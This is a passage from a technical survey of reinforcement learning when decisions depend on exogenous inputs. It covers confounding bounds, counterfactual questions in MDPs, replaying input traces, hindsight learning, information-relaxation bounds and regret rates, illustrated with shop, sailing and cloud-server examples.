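The manager's actual odds were 9 to 1 on high days and 1 to 9 on low days, so any limit below 9 gives a range that excludes the true value of −10. No one can tell from the books alone that 9 is the right limit. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* says that policymakers choose Λ from their prior beliefs, or by comparison with credible bounds from another method. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) improves the estimation of such bounds and the policies based on them, but the bounds are still valid only if the assumed limit is right. If the range is too wide for a decision, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting data that resolve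 the confounding.

Long sequences of decisions widen the ranges. With Λ = 2, the largest weight that the shop's owner might have to give a recorded delivery is twice the smallest. If an outcome depended on ten such decisions in a row, the largest weight could be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the smallest. When the hidden input is independent over time, the owner can avoid this multiplication by applying a worst case separately in each period.

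Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a modified Bellman equation that requires only a known minimum reward, r_min:

Q(s,a) = P(a|s) · { r̂(s,a) + γ Σ p̂(s′|s,a) · V(s′) } + (1 − P(a|s)) · { r_min + γ · min V }.

Here r̂ and p̂ are the recorded averages, P(a|s) is how often the recorded decision-maker chose a in state s, and V(s′) is the highest Q(s′,a′) over all actions a′. When the decision-maker chose another action, the equation uses the lowest reward and the worst next state. The result is a lower bound on what the best policy can achieve after taking action a in state s.

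Maximising this bound can produce a poor policy. In the shop, ignoring the future, the bound for a delivery is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (−60) = −15. The bound for declining is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−60) = −30, because the equation does not use the fact that declining always earns 0. An owner who followed this policy would order every day and lose 10. An owner who added the missing fact would correctly never order.

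Li and colleagues tested their method on twelve Atari video games. An expert program played with the whole screen visible, and the learner trained on the expert's moves with part of the screen masked. In Pong, for example, the expert hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the data than they were. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the new method averaged 1.04 and beat the expert in seven games. Two standard methods trained on the same kind of data averaged 0.10 and 0.09.

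A learner that played the masked games itself averaged only 0.13 after the same million steps, but began to improve after about three million. The experiments also go beyond the theory, which assumes that the hidden input is drawn afresh in each period, whereas an opponent's position in Pong depends on its previous position.

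## What would have happened under the same inputs

Records that include the inputs can show what would have happened on a particular day if the decision-maker had acted differently. An MDP leaves this counterfactual question open because its transition probabilities give the chance of each outcome for one action at a time. They do not determine which outcomes of two actions would occur together under the same input.

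### Two tables for one MDP

In the earlier sailing example from Sinclair and colleagues, route 1 takes 100 and route 2 takes 1 in an east wind, which has probability 0.49. In a west wind, route 1 takes 50 and route 2 takes 51. We treat these durations as exact and compare them with a second table that combines the same durations differently.

| Probability | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 100 | 51 |
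| 0.49 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 51 |

Route 1 still takes 100 with probability 0.49 and 50 with probability 0.51. Route 2 still takes 1 with probability 0.49 and 51 with probability 0.51. An MDP contains only these separate distributions, so both tables give the same MDP, the same averages of 74.5 and 26.5, and the same best policy, which is to always take route 2.

The value of foresight differs between the two tables, however. In the original example, a sailor who knew the wind in advance would average 25.99. In the second table, a sailor who knew the conditions in advance would average 0.49 × 51 + 0.49 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 26.48, which is almost the same as 26.5.

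The difference is larger for a single trip. Suppose the sailor took route 2 and needed 51. In the original example the wind must have been from the west, so route 1 would have taken 50. In the second table, route 1 would have taken 100 with probability 0.49/0.51 = 0.96.

If the sailor takes one route per trip and never notes the wind, no number of trips can show which table is right. The sailor can find out by logging the wind and how long each route takes in each wind.

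### Structural causal models

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, study the same ambiguity in MDPs generally. A structural causal model computes each variable from other variables and a random input of its own. An MDP takes this form once someone chooses a transition function s′ = f(s,a,u) that reproduces its transition probabilities. One then answers a counterfactual question in three steps:

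1. Use what happened to update the probabilities of the input u.
2. Replace the action with the one of interest.
3. Apply f to the updated input.

In the earlier example, an ill patient recovers with probability 0.3 if the doctor waits and 0.6 if the doctor treats. Suppose the doctor waited and the patient stayed ill. In the inverse-distribution construction, staying ill means that u was at least 0.3, and treatment works if u is below 0.6, so treatment would have worked with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. In the lifting construction with independent entries, the failure to recover gives no information about whether treatment would have worked, so the probability is still 0.6.

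Even the order of the segments in the inverse-distribution construction can change the counterfactual outcome. In an example by Oberst and Sontag, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. Outcome 2 occurred. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then u was between 0.25 and 0.5, and the alternative would have led to outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, u was in the same range, but the alternative would have led to outcome 4.

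Outcome 3 is a strange answer because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with a condition called counterfactual stability, which lets the outcome change from i to j only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. Their Gumbel-max model meets this condition. It scores each possible next state s′ as log p(s′|s,a) plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, then moves to the state with the highest score. The noise stays the same when the action changes.

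Later work, such as *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), adopted the Gumbel-max model to get a single answer. But this choice cannot be tested with data, and *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example where it produces odd results. In the example, a system with three states moved from state 0 to state 1. Had it started in state 1 instead, the Gumbel-max model would give state 2 a higher probability than the ordinary transition probability, and state 0 a lower one, although the observed move gives no reason to favour either.

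The alternative is to calculate the range of answers across all transition functions that fit the MDP. For the patient, the chance that treatment would have worked lies between 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. The lower figure is correct if treatment never prevents a recovery that would have happened without it. This assumption, called monotonicity, is plausible for many treatments but also cannot be tested.

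Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, derive formulas for such ranges that also allow for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Their general model uses the same lists of next states as the lifting construction. They note that the ranges are often as wide as 0 to 1 without further assumptions, so they also assume counterfactual stability and a form of monotonicity. They then look for the fewest action changes that would have led to a better outcome under every model that remains possible.

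The ambiguity does not affect the choice of policy, because a policy's expected reward depends only on the MDP. It matters when someone asks about a particular case, such as whether a patient died because of a doctor's mistake.

### Replaying an input trace

If the inputs are on record and the functions f and r are known, there is no need to guess u. One can start from the initial state, let a policy choose each action from the information it would have had, and use the recorded input to calculate the reward and the next state. Sinclair and colleagues show that a policy's expected reward equals its average reward over all possible traces, so averaging over recorded traces gives an unbiased estimate of that expected reward.

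Suppose the shop's demand was high, high, low and high on its first four days. Replaying this trace gives the following results.

| Policy | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take every delivery | 40 | 40 | −60 | 40 | 60 |
| Take it after a high day | 0 | 40 | −60 | 0 | −20 |
| Take it after two high days | 0 | 0 | −60 | 0 | −60 |
| Know the whole trace | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 120 |

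The demand record is enough to fill in this table, even if the shopkeeper never took a delivery. The regime need not be recorded, because profit depends only on demand, and keeping the days in order preserves the dependence between them that the regime creates.

Four days are far too few to rank the policies reliably. The table ranks the three feasible policies in the reverse of their long-run order, where they earn −10, 2.2 and 3.3 per day. A search through many policies will also find some that fit the recorded days by luck, so it is wise to hold back some traces for a final test.

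*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* uses replay as a method of proof. It compares the learner's path with the path the best policy would have followed under the same inputs, even though nobody observed that second path.

### Comparing actions on the same trace

Replay also lets us compare two actions directly under the same input. Sinclair and colleagues argue that this needs less data, because the durations of two sailing routes usually rise and fall together with the wind. In their own table, however, route 1 is slowest when route 2 is fastest.

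Suppose a sailor logs the wind on 100 trips and uses it to calculate how long each trip would take on both routes. The estimated difference between the routes will typically be within about 5 of the true value, 48. A sailor who keeps no log and takes each route 50 times has the same typical error. In the second table, where the durations mostly rise and fall together, the typical error is only 0.7 with the log but still 5 without it. The benefit of calculating both durations from the same wind therefore depends on how they vary together, which the MDP does not specify.

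Replay has an advantage even in the unfavourable case. The sailor with the log never needs to take route 1, while the other sailor takes it 50 times, at an average cost of 48 per trip.

### Baselines that depend on the inputs

Mao and colleagues use recorded inputs to improve policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. These methods train a policy that chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s), which depends on adjustable parameters. After each run, every action contributes

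∇log π(a|s) · (R − b)

to the update of the parameters. Here R is the total reward from that action onward, b is a number called the baseline, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. An action that does better than the baseline becomes more likely, and one that does worse becomes less likely. The usual baseline is the average total reward from state s.

In one of their examples, a program sends each arriving job to one of two equally fast servers. It observes only the lengths of the two queues, and the best policy is to choose the shorter one. But if a burst of large jobs follows a good decision, both queues grow and R falls below the baseline, so the update makes the good decision less likely. Likewise, a quiet spell after a bad decision can raise R above the baseline, and the update then makes that decision more likely.

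An input-dependent baseline b(s,z) is the average total reward from state s when the inputs from then on are z. Training with it works as follows:

1. Record or generate an input trace.
2. Run the current policy on that trace several times. Its random choices differ between runs, but the inputs do not.
3. For each step, estimate the average total reward from that state onward on this trace.
4. Subtract this average from the total reward in each run, and update the policy with the difference.
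5. Repeat with another trace.

In an example adapted from Mao and colleagues, a walker takes one step forward (a = 1) or back (a = −1) with equal probability, the wind adds z = 10 or z = −10, and the reward is a + z. With one parameter that controls the chance of stepping forward, ∇log π(a|s) is a/2. The usual baseline is 0, so a forward step against the wind contributes ½ × (1 − 10) = −4.5, which makes forward steps less likely. A forward step with the wind contributes 5.5. The average, 0.5, correctly makes forward steps more likely, but a learner needs many steps to estimate it. If the baseline is b = z instead, every step contributes exactly 0.5.

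Knowing the future inputs adds no bias, because the policy chooses its action without knowing them and the action does not change them. For a given s and z, the baseline is therefore the same number b whichever action the policy takes. Its average effect on the update is

Σ π(a|s) · ∇log π(a|s) · b = b · Σ ∇π(a|s) = b · ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over the actions. The last step holds because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1. The trained policy does not need the future inputs, which serve only to judge its actions during training.

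With two servers, the variance of the updates was 50 times lower with the new baseline than with the usual one, and the reward in tests was 33% higher. Only the policy trained with the new baseline came close to always choosing the shorter queue. In tests with ten servers of different speeds and with video streaming, the improvement was 25–33%. The simulated robots' reward ranged from 25% higher to three times as high.

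Estimating the baseline is the difficult part because it depends on a whole sequence of inputs. A neural network that took the sequence as input did not significantly improve results. Mao and colleagues did better with a separate network for each of ten fixed traces, and later better still with one network that adapts to each new trace after a few runs. They adapt it on half of the runs and use it as the baseline for the other half, then swap the halves, because using the same runs for both would introduce a bias.

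### Hindsight learning

A policy-gradient method still has to find good actions by trial and error. Sinclair and colleagues replace much of this search with calculation. Given a complete trace and known f and r, a planner can compute the highest total reward possible on that trace. For example, if an employer may hire three of five candidates, the planner picks the best three.

No non-anticipative policy can follow such a plan, and imitating the planner's actions can give very poor results. In the sailing example, route 1 is the better choice in hindsight on 51% of trips. A learner that copied the planner's most common choice would always take route 1 and average 74.5. A learner that took route 1 on a random 51% of trips would average 0.51 × 74.5 + 0.49 × 26.5 = 51.0, nearly twice the average time of 26.5 from always taking route 2.

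Hindsight learning imitates the planner's values instead. Let H(s′,z) be the planner's total reward from state s′ when the later inputs are z. For each action, the surrogate policy considers

Q†(s,a) = E[ r(s,a,w) + H(f(s,a,w), z) ],

the average over the next input w and the later inputs z, given the past inputs. It then takes the action with the highest average. Because it averages before choosing, the surrogate policy is non-anticipative. Nothing follows the choice of route in the sailing example, so the averages are the true ones and the surrogate policy takes route 2.

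Calculating these averages at every decision can take too long, so Sinclair and colleagues train a neural network in advance:

1. Draw a recorded trace.
2. Run the current policy on it and note the states that it reaches.
3. In each of these states, calculate for every action the immediate reward plus the planner's total reward on the rest of the trace.
4. Train the network either to predict these totals or to choose actions with high totals.
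5. Repeat with another trace.

The finished network needs neither the planner nor the future inputs.

The surrogate policy can still make mistakes, because it assumes that every decision after the current one will be made with foresight. Suppose a buyer is offered three items in turn, may accept only one, and must decide on each before seeing its value. The first item's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the other two values between 0 and 0.9. Accepting the first item is worth 0.5 on average. The other two are each worth 0.45 on average, but a planner who knew both values would take the better one, which averages 0.6. The surrogate policy compares 0.6 with 0.5 and rejects the first item, so it earns 0.45 on average instead of 0.5.

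Sinclair and colleagues attribute such errors to hindsight bias, which is the amount by which foresight inflates the value of the chosen action minus the amount by which it inflates the value of the truly best action. In the example, the bias is 0.15 − 0 = 0.15, and the actual loss is 0.05. They prove that, on average, the surrogate policy's total loss is at most the sum of the biases in the states it reaches. A large overestimate therefore does no harm if it is the same for all actions.

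How fast the loss grows depends on the problem. If the buyer faces the three items repeatedly, the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In packing items of random, independent sizes into as few bins as possible, the total loss stays below a constant however many items arrive.

### Hiring, airline bookings and virtual machines

Sinclair and colleagues tested hindsight learning on three problems. In the secretary problem, an employer sees candidates one at a time and can hire 60% of them. The learner trained on a single trace. In the airline problem, the learner accepts or rejects booking requests that use up limited capacity. It trained on 100 traces. Both problems are small enough to calculate the optimal policy. The table shows the percentage by which each method fell short of that policy with 5, 10 or 100 arrivals.

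| Method | Hiring, 5 | Hiring, 10 | Hiring, 100 | Airline, 5 | Airline, 10 | Airline, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate policy | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Hindsight learning | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Q-learning | 24.8 | 25.1 | 3.7 | 32.2 | 26.0 | 16.5 |
| Accept while capacity lasts | 24.8 | 25.1 | 22.4 | 26.5 | 32.9 | 19.2 |

Hindsight learning's advantage over Q-learning is large when there are few arrivals but small when there are 100. In the airline problem, most of hindsight learning's shortfall is not due to hindsight bias, since the surrogate policy does much better. Sinclair and colleagues attribute this gap to the learner not having visited all the relevant states.

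The third problem was to place virtual machines on as few physical servers as possible. In a simplified version with 80 servers, the researchers replayed real requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud and assumed the operator knows how long each virtual machine will run. They compared each method with Best Fit, a common rule that chooses the server with the least capacity left over.

| Method | Servers saved compared with Best Fit |
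|---|---|
| Planner that knows the whole trace (upper bound) | 4.96 |
| Hindsight learning, trained to choose actions | 4.33 |
| Hindsight learning, trained to predict totals | 3.71 |
| Policy gradient with the baseline of Mao and colleagues | −0.06 |
| Three standard reinforcement learning methods | −0.50 to −0.64 |

The input-dependent baseline helped here too, but only enough to match Best Fit. Hindsight learning reached 87% of the upper bound, so a better policy could not have saved much more.

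The gains were smaller in a realistic test on five clusters of servers, where the operator did not know how long the virtual machines would run and planning had to be approximate because exact planning was too slow. Over 44 days, hindsight learning saved between 0.02 and 3.20 servers per cluster, or 0.1–0.7%, and the savings were statistically significant in three of the five clusters. A standard method did worse than Best Fit in four clusters. Each cluster had only one test trace, so it is unclear how much the savings would vary under other demand. Even small percentages can be worth millions of dollars a year to a large cloud provider.

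### Charging for foresight

The average total reward of a planner who knows every input is also an upper bound on what any non-anticipative policy can earn on average. But the bound can be too high to be informative. In the example with three items, a buyer who knew all the values would earn 0.70 on average, while the best feasible policy earns 0.5.

Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, developed a general way to tighten such bounds, building on earlier methods for pricing financial options. Their method lets the planner see future inputs but subtracts a penalty from its reward for using them. The penalty must average zero or less for every policy that does not use foresight. Such policies then earn at least as much on average as before, so the planner's average reward after penalties is still an upper bound on what they can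 earn.

El Shar and Jiang (2020), in *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning*, construct the penalty from an estimate V̂ of the value of each state. In each period, the planner pays

γ · { V̂(f(s,a,w)) − Σ P(w′) · V̂(f(s,a,w′)) },

where the sum runs over all values w′ that the input could have taken. This is the discounted value of the state that the planner reaches, minus the average value of the states that the same action could have led to. A planner who picks an action because of a lucky input has to pay back the luck. If the reward depends on the input too, the penalty must include the same kind of difference for the reward.

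In the three-item example, let the penalty for accepting an item be its value minus its average value. Accepting the first item then yields exactly 0.5 whatever its value, and accepting either of the others yields 0.45. The planner can do no better than 0.5, so the bound is exact. Half the penalty also gives a valid bound, but a looser one of 0.59.

The ideal penalty always gives an exact bound. As *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (2019) explains, it removes precisely the extra profit from future information, so the planner has no reason to depart from the optimal policy. But calculating it requires the true values, which would make a bound unnecessary, so Brown and Smith (2022), in a review also titled *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, recommend penalties based on approximate values. The resulting bounds are mainly used to judge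 whether a simple policy is good enough. If the buyer's policy earns 0.45, a much better policy might exist under the bound of 0.70, but under the bound of 0.5 no policy can add more than 0.05.

The choice of transition function matters less for bounds than for counterfactual questions. The two sailing tables give lower bounds of 25.99 and 26.48 on the best average duration. Both bounds are valid because the best average is the same under either table, so an analyst who knew only the MDP could use the tighter one.

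El Shar and Jiang also use the bounds for learning. After each ordinary Q-learning update, their algorithm takes its current estimates as V̂, calculates upper and lower bounds from simulated or stored inputs, and moves any estimate outside the bounds back inside. The algorithm needs a known f and inputs that are independent over time, but the distribution of the inputs can be unknown. It learned faster than Q-learning on five test problems. Sinclair and colleagues object that such methods need hand-made penalties and a planner that can still solve the problem with those penalties included. Hindsight learning needs neither, but it introduces some bias.

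### When replay goes wrong

Replay requires a record of every input that affects the rewards or the next state, including inputs the decision-maker did not see before acting. In the earlier example, a shop had 5 units and 8 customers, so it recorded only 5 sales. If an analyst replays that day with a stock of 8 and treats the 5 sales as demand, 3 units appear to go unsold, although all 8 would have sold. This makes larger stocks look less profitable than they are.

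Input-dependent baselines also need several runs on the same trace. Repeating a trace is easy in a simulator, and an engineer can sometimes reapply recorded forces to a real robot. Mao and colleagues leave open how to learn such a baseline efficiently when the inputs cannot be repeated.

The actions must also not influence the trace. Suppose a cloud operator received 100 requests and rejected 10, and the customers resubmitted those 10 an hour later, so the log contains 110 arrivals. A policy that could have placed every request immediately would have received only 100, but the replay includes all 110. If the log identifies which requests are repeats, the operator can fix this by using only the 100 original requests as input and computing the repeats in the transition function.

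The same problem biases the baseline of Mao and colleagues. If an action changes the later inputs, a baseline calculated from those inputs differs between actions, and subtracting it removes part of the action's effect. Sinclair and colleagues leave to future work the case where actions have a limited influence on the inputs.

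## How much seeing the input speeds up learning

A learner that knows the transition and reward functions has only the input's distribution left to learn, and how quickly it learns this depends on whether it sees the inputs. Wan and colleagues compare two such learners when inputs are independent over time. One sees each input right after its decision, while the other never sees any and has to infer the distribution from states and rewards.

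### Regret and effective dimension

Both learners go through K episodes, each of which lasts H periods and begins in the same state s₁. Before each episode the learner fixes a policy. Its regret is

Regret(K) = Σ { V*(s₁) − Vₖ(s₁) },

where V* is the value of the best policy, Vₖ is the value of the policy in episode k, and the sum runs over all K episodes. Each period's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the regret can't exceed HK. If it grows like √K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

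The difficulty of learning depends on what Wan and colleagues call the effective dimension, r (not to be confused with the reward r(s,a)). This is the rank of a table with one column for each value of the input. The table has a row for every combination of state, action and possible next state, with a 1 where the input leads to that next state and a 0 elsewhere. It also has a row for every combination of state and action, which lists the reward for each value of the input. The rank is the largest number of rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others.

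For example, suppose the shop also has days of medium demand, on which the extra delivery loses 10.

| Row | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the only state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for taking the delivery | −60 | −10 | 40 |
| Reward for declining it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is all zeros, so r = 2 although the input has three values. A medium day counts as half a low day and half a high one. The first row contains nothing to learn, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The shopkeeper therefore has to learn only one number, the delivery's average profit.

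Inventory problems allow no such reduction. If the shelf is empty and the largest possible order arrives, each level of demand leaves a different amount of stock, so r equals the number of demand levels. In both cases the learner can calculate r before collecting any data.

### The bounds for r = 25

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the lowest regret that a learner can guarantee is of order

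- H · r · √K if it never sees the input,
- H · √(rK) if it sees the input after each decision.

For each rate, Wan and colleagues prove that an algorithm achieves it and that no algorithm does better on a particular hard problem. They compare the two rates with a known lower bound of H · √(SAK) for general MDPs with S states and A actions.

In an example inventory problem, stock, orders and demand each have 25 levels, and orders take two periods to arrive. The problem has r = 25, 25³ = 15,625 states and 25 actions. With H = 10, an episode can earn at most 10. The table shows roughly how many episodes it takes for the average regret per episode to fall to 0.5.

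| Learner | Regret | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the input | 50√K | 10,000 |
| Never sees the input | 250√K | 250,000 |
| General MDP of the same size | at least 6,250√K | 156 million |

The ratios mean more than the numbers, because the missing constants could be large. If orders took three periods to arrive, the last figure would be 25 times higher and the other two would stay the same. The last row describes the hardest MDP of that size, so an ordinary algorithm may do better on this problem.

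Knowing the transition function doesn't always help a learner who never sees the input. That learner's bound is lower than the bound for general MDPs only if r is less than √(SA). In the example of the patient who is well or ill, the lifting construction gives r = 5 even without rewards, while √(SA) is 2. The algorithms can reduce the data needed but not the computation, because they still solve the Bellman equation for every state.

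### Where the factor √r comes from

The hard problem for hidden inputs can be restated as a shop's stocking problem. Suppose a shop sells 25 products that come in red or blue, but has room for only one colour of each. One customer comes each day, equally likely to want any of the products, and wants that product's more popular colour with probability 0.55. Each morning, the shopkeeper chooses which colours to stock without knowing which are more popular.

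If the shopkeeper hears each request, 2,500 customers provide about 100 requests per product. The shares of red and blue requests differ by 0.1 on average, and the typical error in estimating that difference is also 0.1.

If the shopkeeper learns only whether the customer bought something, the evidence is much weaker. Changing the colour of one product changes the chance of a sale by 0.1/25 = 0.004. The shopkeeper can test all the products at once by choosing colours at random, but the typical error for each one after n days is about 1/√n. It falls to 0.004 only after 62,500 days, 25 times as long. Average regret falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, so needing 25 times as many episodes means √25 = 5 times the regret after the same number of episodes.

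The effective dimension here is 26 because the row of ones adds 1. Wan and colleagues obtain the factor H by repeating the first period's reward in every later period of the episode, where it reveals nothing new.

The two learners also need different algorithms. The learner that sees the input can use a plug-in method, which counts how often each input has occurred, treats those frequencies as the true probabilities, and follows the best policy for them in the next episode. The learner that doesn't see the input uses HF-UCRL-VTR⁺, a method by Zhou and Gu that estimates the unknown probabilities by regression and keeps a range of plausible values. It then plans as if the most favorable values in that range were true, so it tries actions that might be good.

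If the hidden input's distribution differs between the periods of an episode, the regret rises to order H^(3/2) · r · √K. With H = 10, that is about three times as much.

### Inventory and airline experiments

Wan and colleagues tested both methods on inventory and airline booking problems. The table shows how far, in per cent, each method was from the optimal policy in the last of 500 episodes, averaged over 250 runs. Zeros include averages that were slightly better than the optimum by chance.

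| Problem | Plug-in, input seen | HF-UCRL-VTR⁺, input hidden | Q-learning | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, 10 periods, orders take two periods | 2 | 0 | 58 | 59 |
| Inventory, 10 periods, immediate delivery | 1 | 0 | 45 | 165 |
| Inventory, 1 period, immediate delivery | 0 | 2 | 2 | 190 |
| Inventory, demand alternates between low and high | 73 | 71 | 68 | 635 |
| Airline, constant arrival odds | 0 | 2 | 7 | 48 |
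| Airline, premium customers arrive late | 0 | 1 | 18 | 50 |

In the first problem, Q-learning was still no better than acting at random. A method that learns the best base-stock level ended 23% above the optimal cost, mainly because even the best base-stock policy costs 18% more than the optimal policy when orders take time to arrive.

With alternating demand, both new methods failed because they assumed the same distribution in every period. Versions that estimate each period separately ended 0% and 18% above the optimum. The airline's arrival probabilities also changed during an episode, but the versions that assume one distribution did well because a policy that ignores the changes is almost as good as the best one.

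The experiments show no clear advantage from seeing the input. One reason may be that results from the last episode leave out losses from earlier episodes, which regret includes. Another is that demand was not completely hidden in the inventory problems. In the formal model, the learner is given each period's cost and the cost of a lost sale, which is 8. If the shelf is empty and the period's cost is 16, two customers must have left without buying. An algorithm that used this information could reconstruct demand and apply the plug-in method. A real shop could not do this because it isn't told the cost of its lost sales.

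### Inputs with memory that the learner sees

Maran and colleagues study inputs that depend on their own past values and that the learner sees before acting. Demand that arrives after the shopkeeper orders fits their model if the state records the stock just after the last order. Each morning, the shopkeeper subtracts yesterday's demand from that stock before ordering again.

Their first algorithm, ExAVI, counts how often each input value follows each other value and plans with those frequencies. With m input values, its regret is at most of order

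H² · √(mK) + H³ · m².

The number of other states and the number of actions appear only in logarithms. For a comparable algorithm that doesn't use this structure, both multiply m under the square root.

The second algorithm, ExAQ, is a form of Q-learning with regret of order √(H⁵mK). It uses each observed change in the input to update the estimates for every action in every state that shares the old input value. Ordinary Q-learning updates only one estimate per period, so it needs more data but less computation. In a trading problem with 101 possible holdings and 101 possible targets, ExAQ updates 10,201 estimates after a single price change.

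Maran and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(mK). Suppose each episode begins with one of N equally likely weather types, and each type has its own unknown odds, close to even, of a busy or quiet day. The learner bets on whether the day will be busy or quiet. Each type comes up about K/N times and adds about √(K/N) to the regret before its odds become clear, so the N types together add about N · √(K/N) = √(NK). The lower bound matches the algorithms' regret bounds in K and m, but not in H.

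In the experiments, a taxi had to avoid random traffic jams, a trader had to sell shares during a day, and an elevator had to collect office workers. ExAVI learned the taxi problem within a few episodes, while UCBVI, a standard algorithm that explores, needed thousands. In the elevator problem, Q-learning took nearly 3,000 episodes to match ExAQ's performance after its first few. In the trading problem, ExAQ needed 10 to 100 episodes. PPO, a widely used deep-learning method, reached a similar return, but its results were unstable.

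Part of this advantage comes from the researchers giving ExAVI and ExAQ the rules for how the taxi moves, which the other algorithms had to learn. The traffic jams and the elevator's passengers were also independent from one period to the next, so only the trading problem tested the algorithms on an input that depends on its past values.

### When exploration is unnecessary

Neither the plug-in method nor ExAVI tries an action just to learn from it. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* studies this approach in general. Its simplest algorithm, PTO (predict, then optimise), again counts the input's transitions and follows the best policy for the estimated model. PTO's regret is at most of order H² · m · √K.

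Exploration is unnecessary because the learner can replay the recorded inputs to evaluate actions it never took. With a single period and A actions, the upper bound on regret grows only with √(log A), so it is about 1.7 times as large for 1,000 actions as for 10.

This requires knowing both the transition function and the reward function. The paper proves that if either is unknown, every purely greedy algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to K on some problem. For example, suppose a new product earns 40 with probability 0.7 and loses 60 with probability 0.3, and the shopkeeper sees the result only by stocking it. The product earns 10 per day on average, but if it loses money on the first day, a greedy shopkeeper estimates its value at −60 and never stocks it again. This happens with probability 0.3, so the expected regret grows by at least about 3 per day for as long as the shop stays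 open.

A further algorithm, LSVI-PE, handles quantities that vary continuously, such as the charge of a battery. It works with the state just after the action and before the next input, and assumes that the value of this state is a weighted sum of d known features. In each episode it does the following:

1. Estimate the input's transition probabilities from past episodes.
2. Starting from the last period, calculate the value of a few chosen states, called anchors.
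3. Fit the feature weights to these values by least squares.
4. Take the best action according to the fitted values, and record the inputs.

With well-chosen anchors, the regret is of order m · H · √(dK). The guarantee also requires that, one period after an anchor, the new features are a linear function of the old ones and no larger overall. These are strong assumptions. If they fail, the bound gains a term proportional to K and to the error of the linear approximation.

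In simulations with five input values, PTO had lower regret than a version that added optimism to encourage exploration. LSVI-PE also outperformed an optimistic algorithm at controlling energy storage over three horizons. Both comparisons used small problems that satisfy the assumptions, so they mainly confirm that exploring is wasteful when it yields no extra information.

The following bounds all concern a visible input with memory. The last column uses H = 10 and m = 25.

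| Result | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of HF-UCRL-VTR⁺ (Wan and colleagues) | H · m² · √K | 6,250√K |
| PTO | H² · m · √K | 2,500√K |
| ExAQ (Maran and colleagues) | √(H⁵mK) | 1,581√K |
| ExAVI (Maran and colleagues) | H² · √(mK) + H³ · m² | 500√K + 625,000 |
| Lower bound (Maran and colleagues) | √(mK) | 5√K |

ExAVI and PTO are nearly the same algorithm, so the difference between their bounds probably comes more from the proofs than from the methods. ExAVI has the best bound for large K, but that bound has such a large fixed term that it exceeds HK, the largest possible regret, until about 76,000 episodes.

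### The combination that none of them covers

All three papers assume that the learner knows the transition and reward functions. They differ in what they allow the input to do.

| Paper | Input without memory | Visible input with memory | Hidden input with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Yes, seen or hidden | Yes | No |
| Maran and colleagues | Yes, if seen | Yes | No |
| *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* | Yes, if seen | Yes | No |

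None of these results gives a guarantee for an input that is hidden, has memory and follows an unknown distribution. The hidden-input result of Wan and colleagues doesn't extend directly to this case because it treats the input's probabilities as fixed weights, which can be estimated using data from every period. With memory, those weights change with the history. For hidden inputs in general, the lower bounds for latent MDPs show that learning can take exponentially many episodes.

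The original shop falls into this gap if the shopkeeper doesn't know how long regimes last or how they affect demand. Because demand is visible, the shopkeeper can approximate it as an input that depends only on its last four values. The bound for learning the best policy under this approximation is of order 2⁵ · H · √K = 32H√K. That policy earns 3.55 per day instead of the 3.58 possible with full memory, so the shopkeeper also loses 0.03 per day permanently.

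*A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (2026) proves a regret bound for a simpler problem, in which decisions have no lasting effect on a visible state and a hidden state changes over time. If the influence of the initial hidden state fades exponentially, the regret after T periods is at most of order T^(7/8). When T is 100 million, T^(7/8) is 10 million, while √T is 10,000. The paper gives no matching lower bound and suggests that a method that does not learn in separate stages might do better, so it is unclear how much of this slowness is unavoidable.
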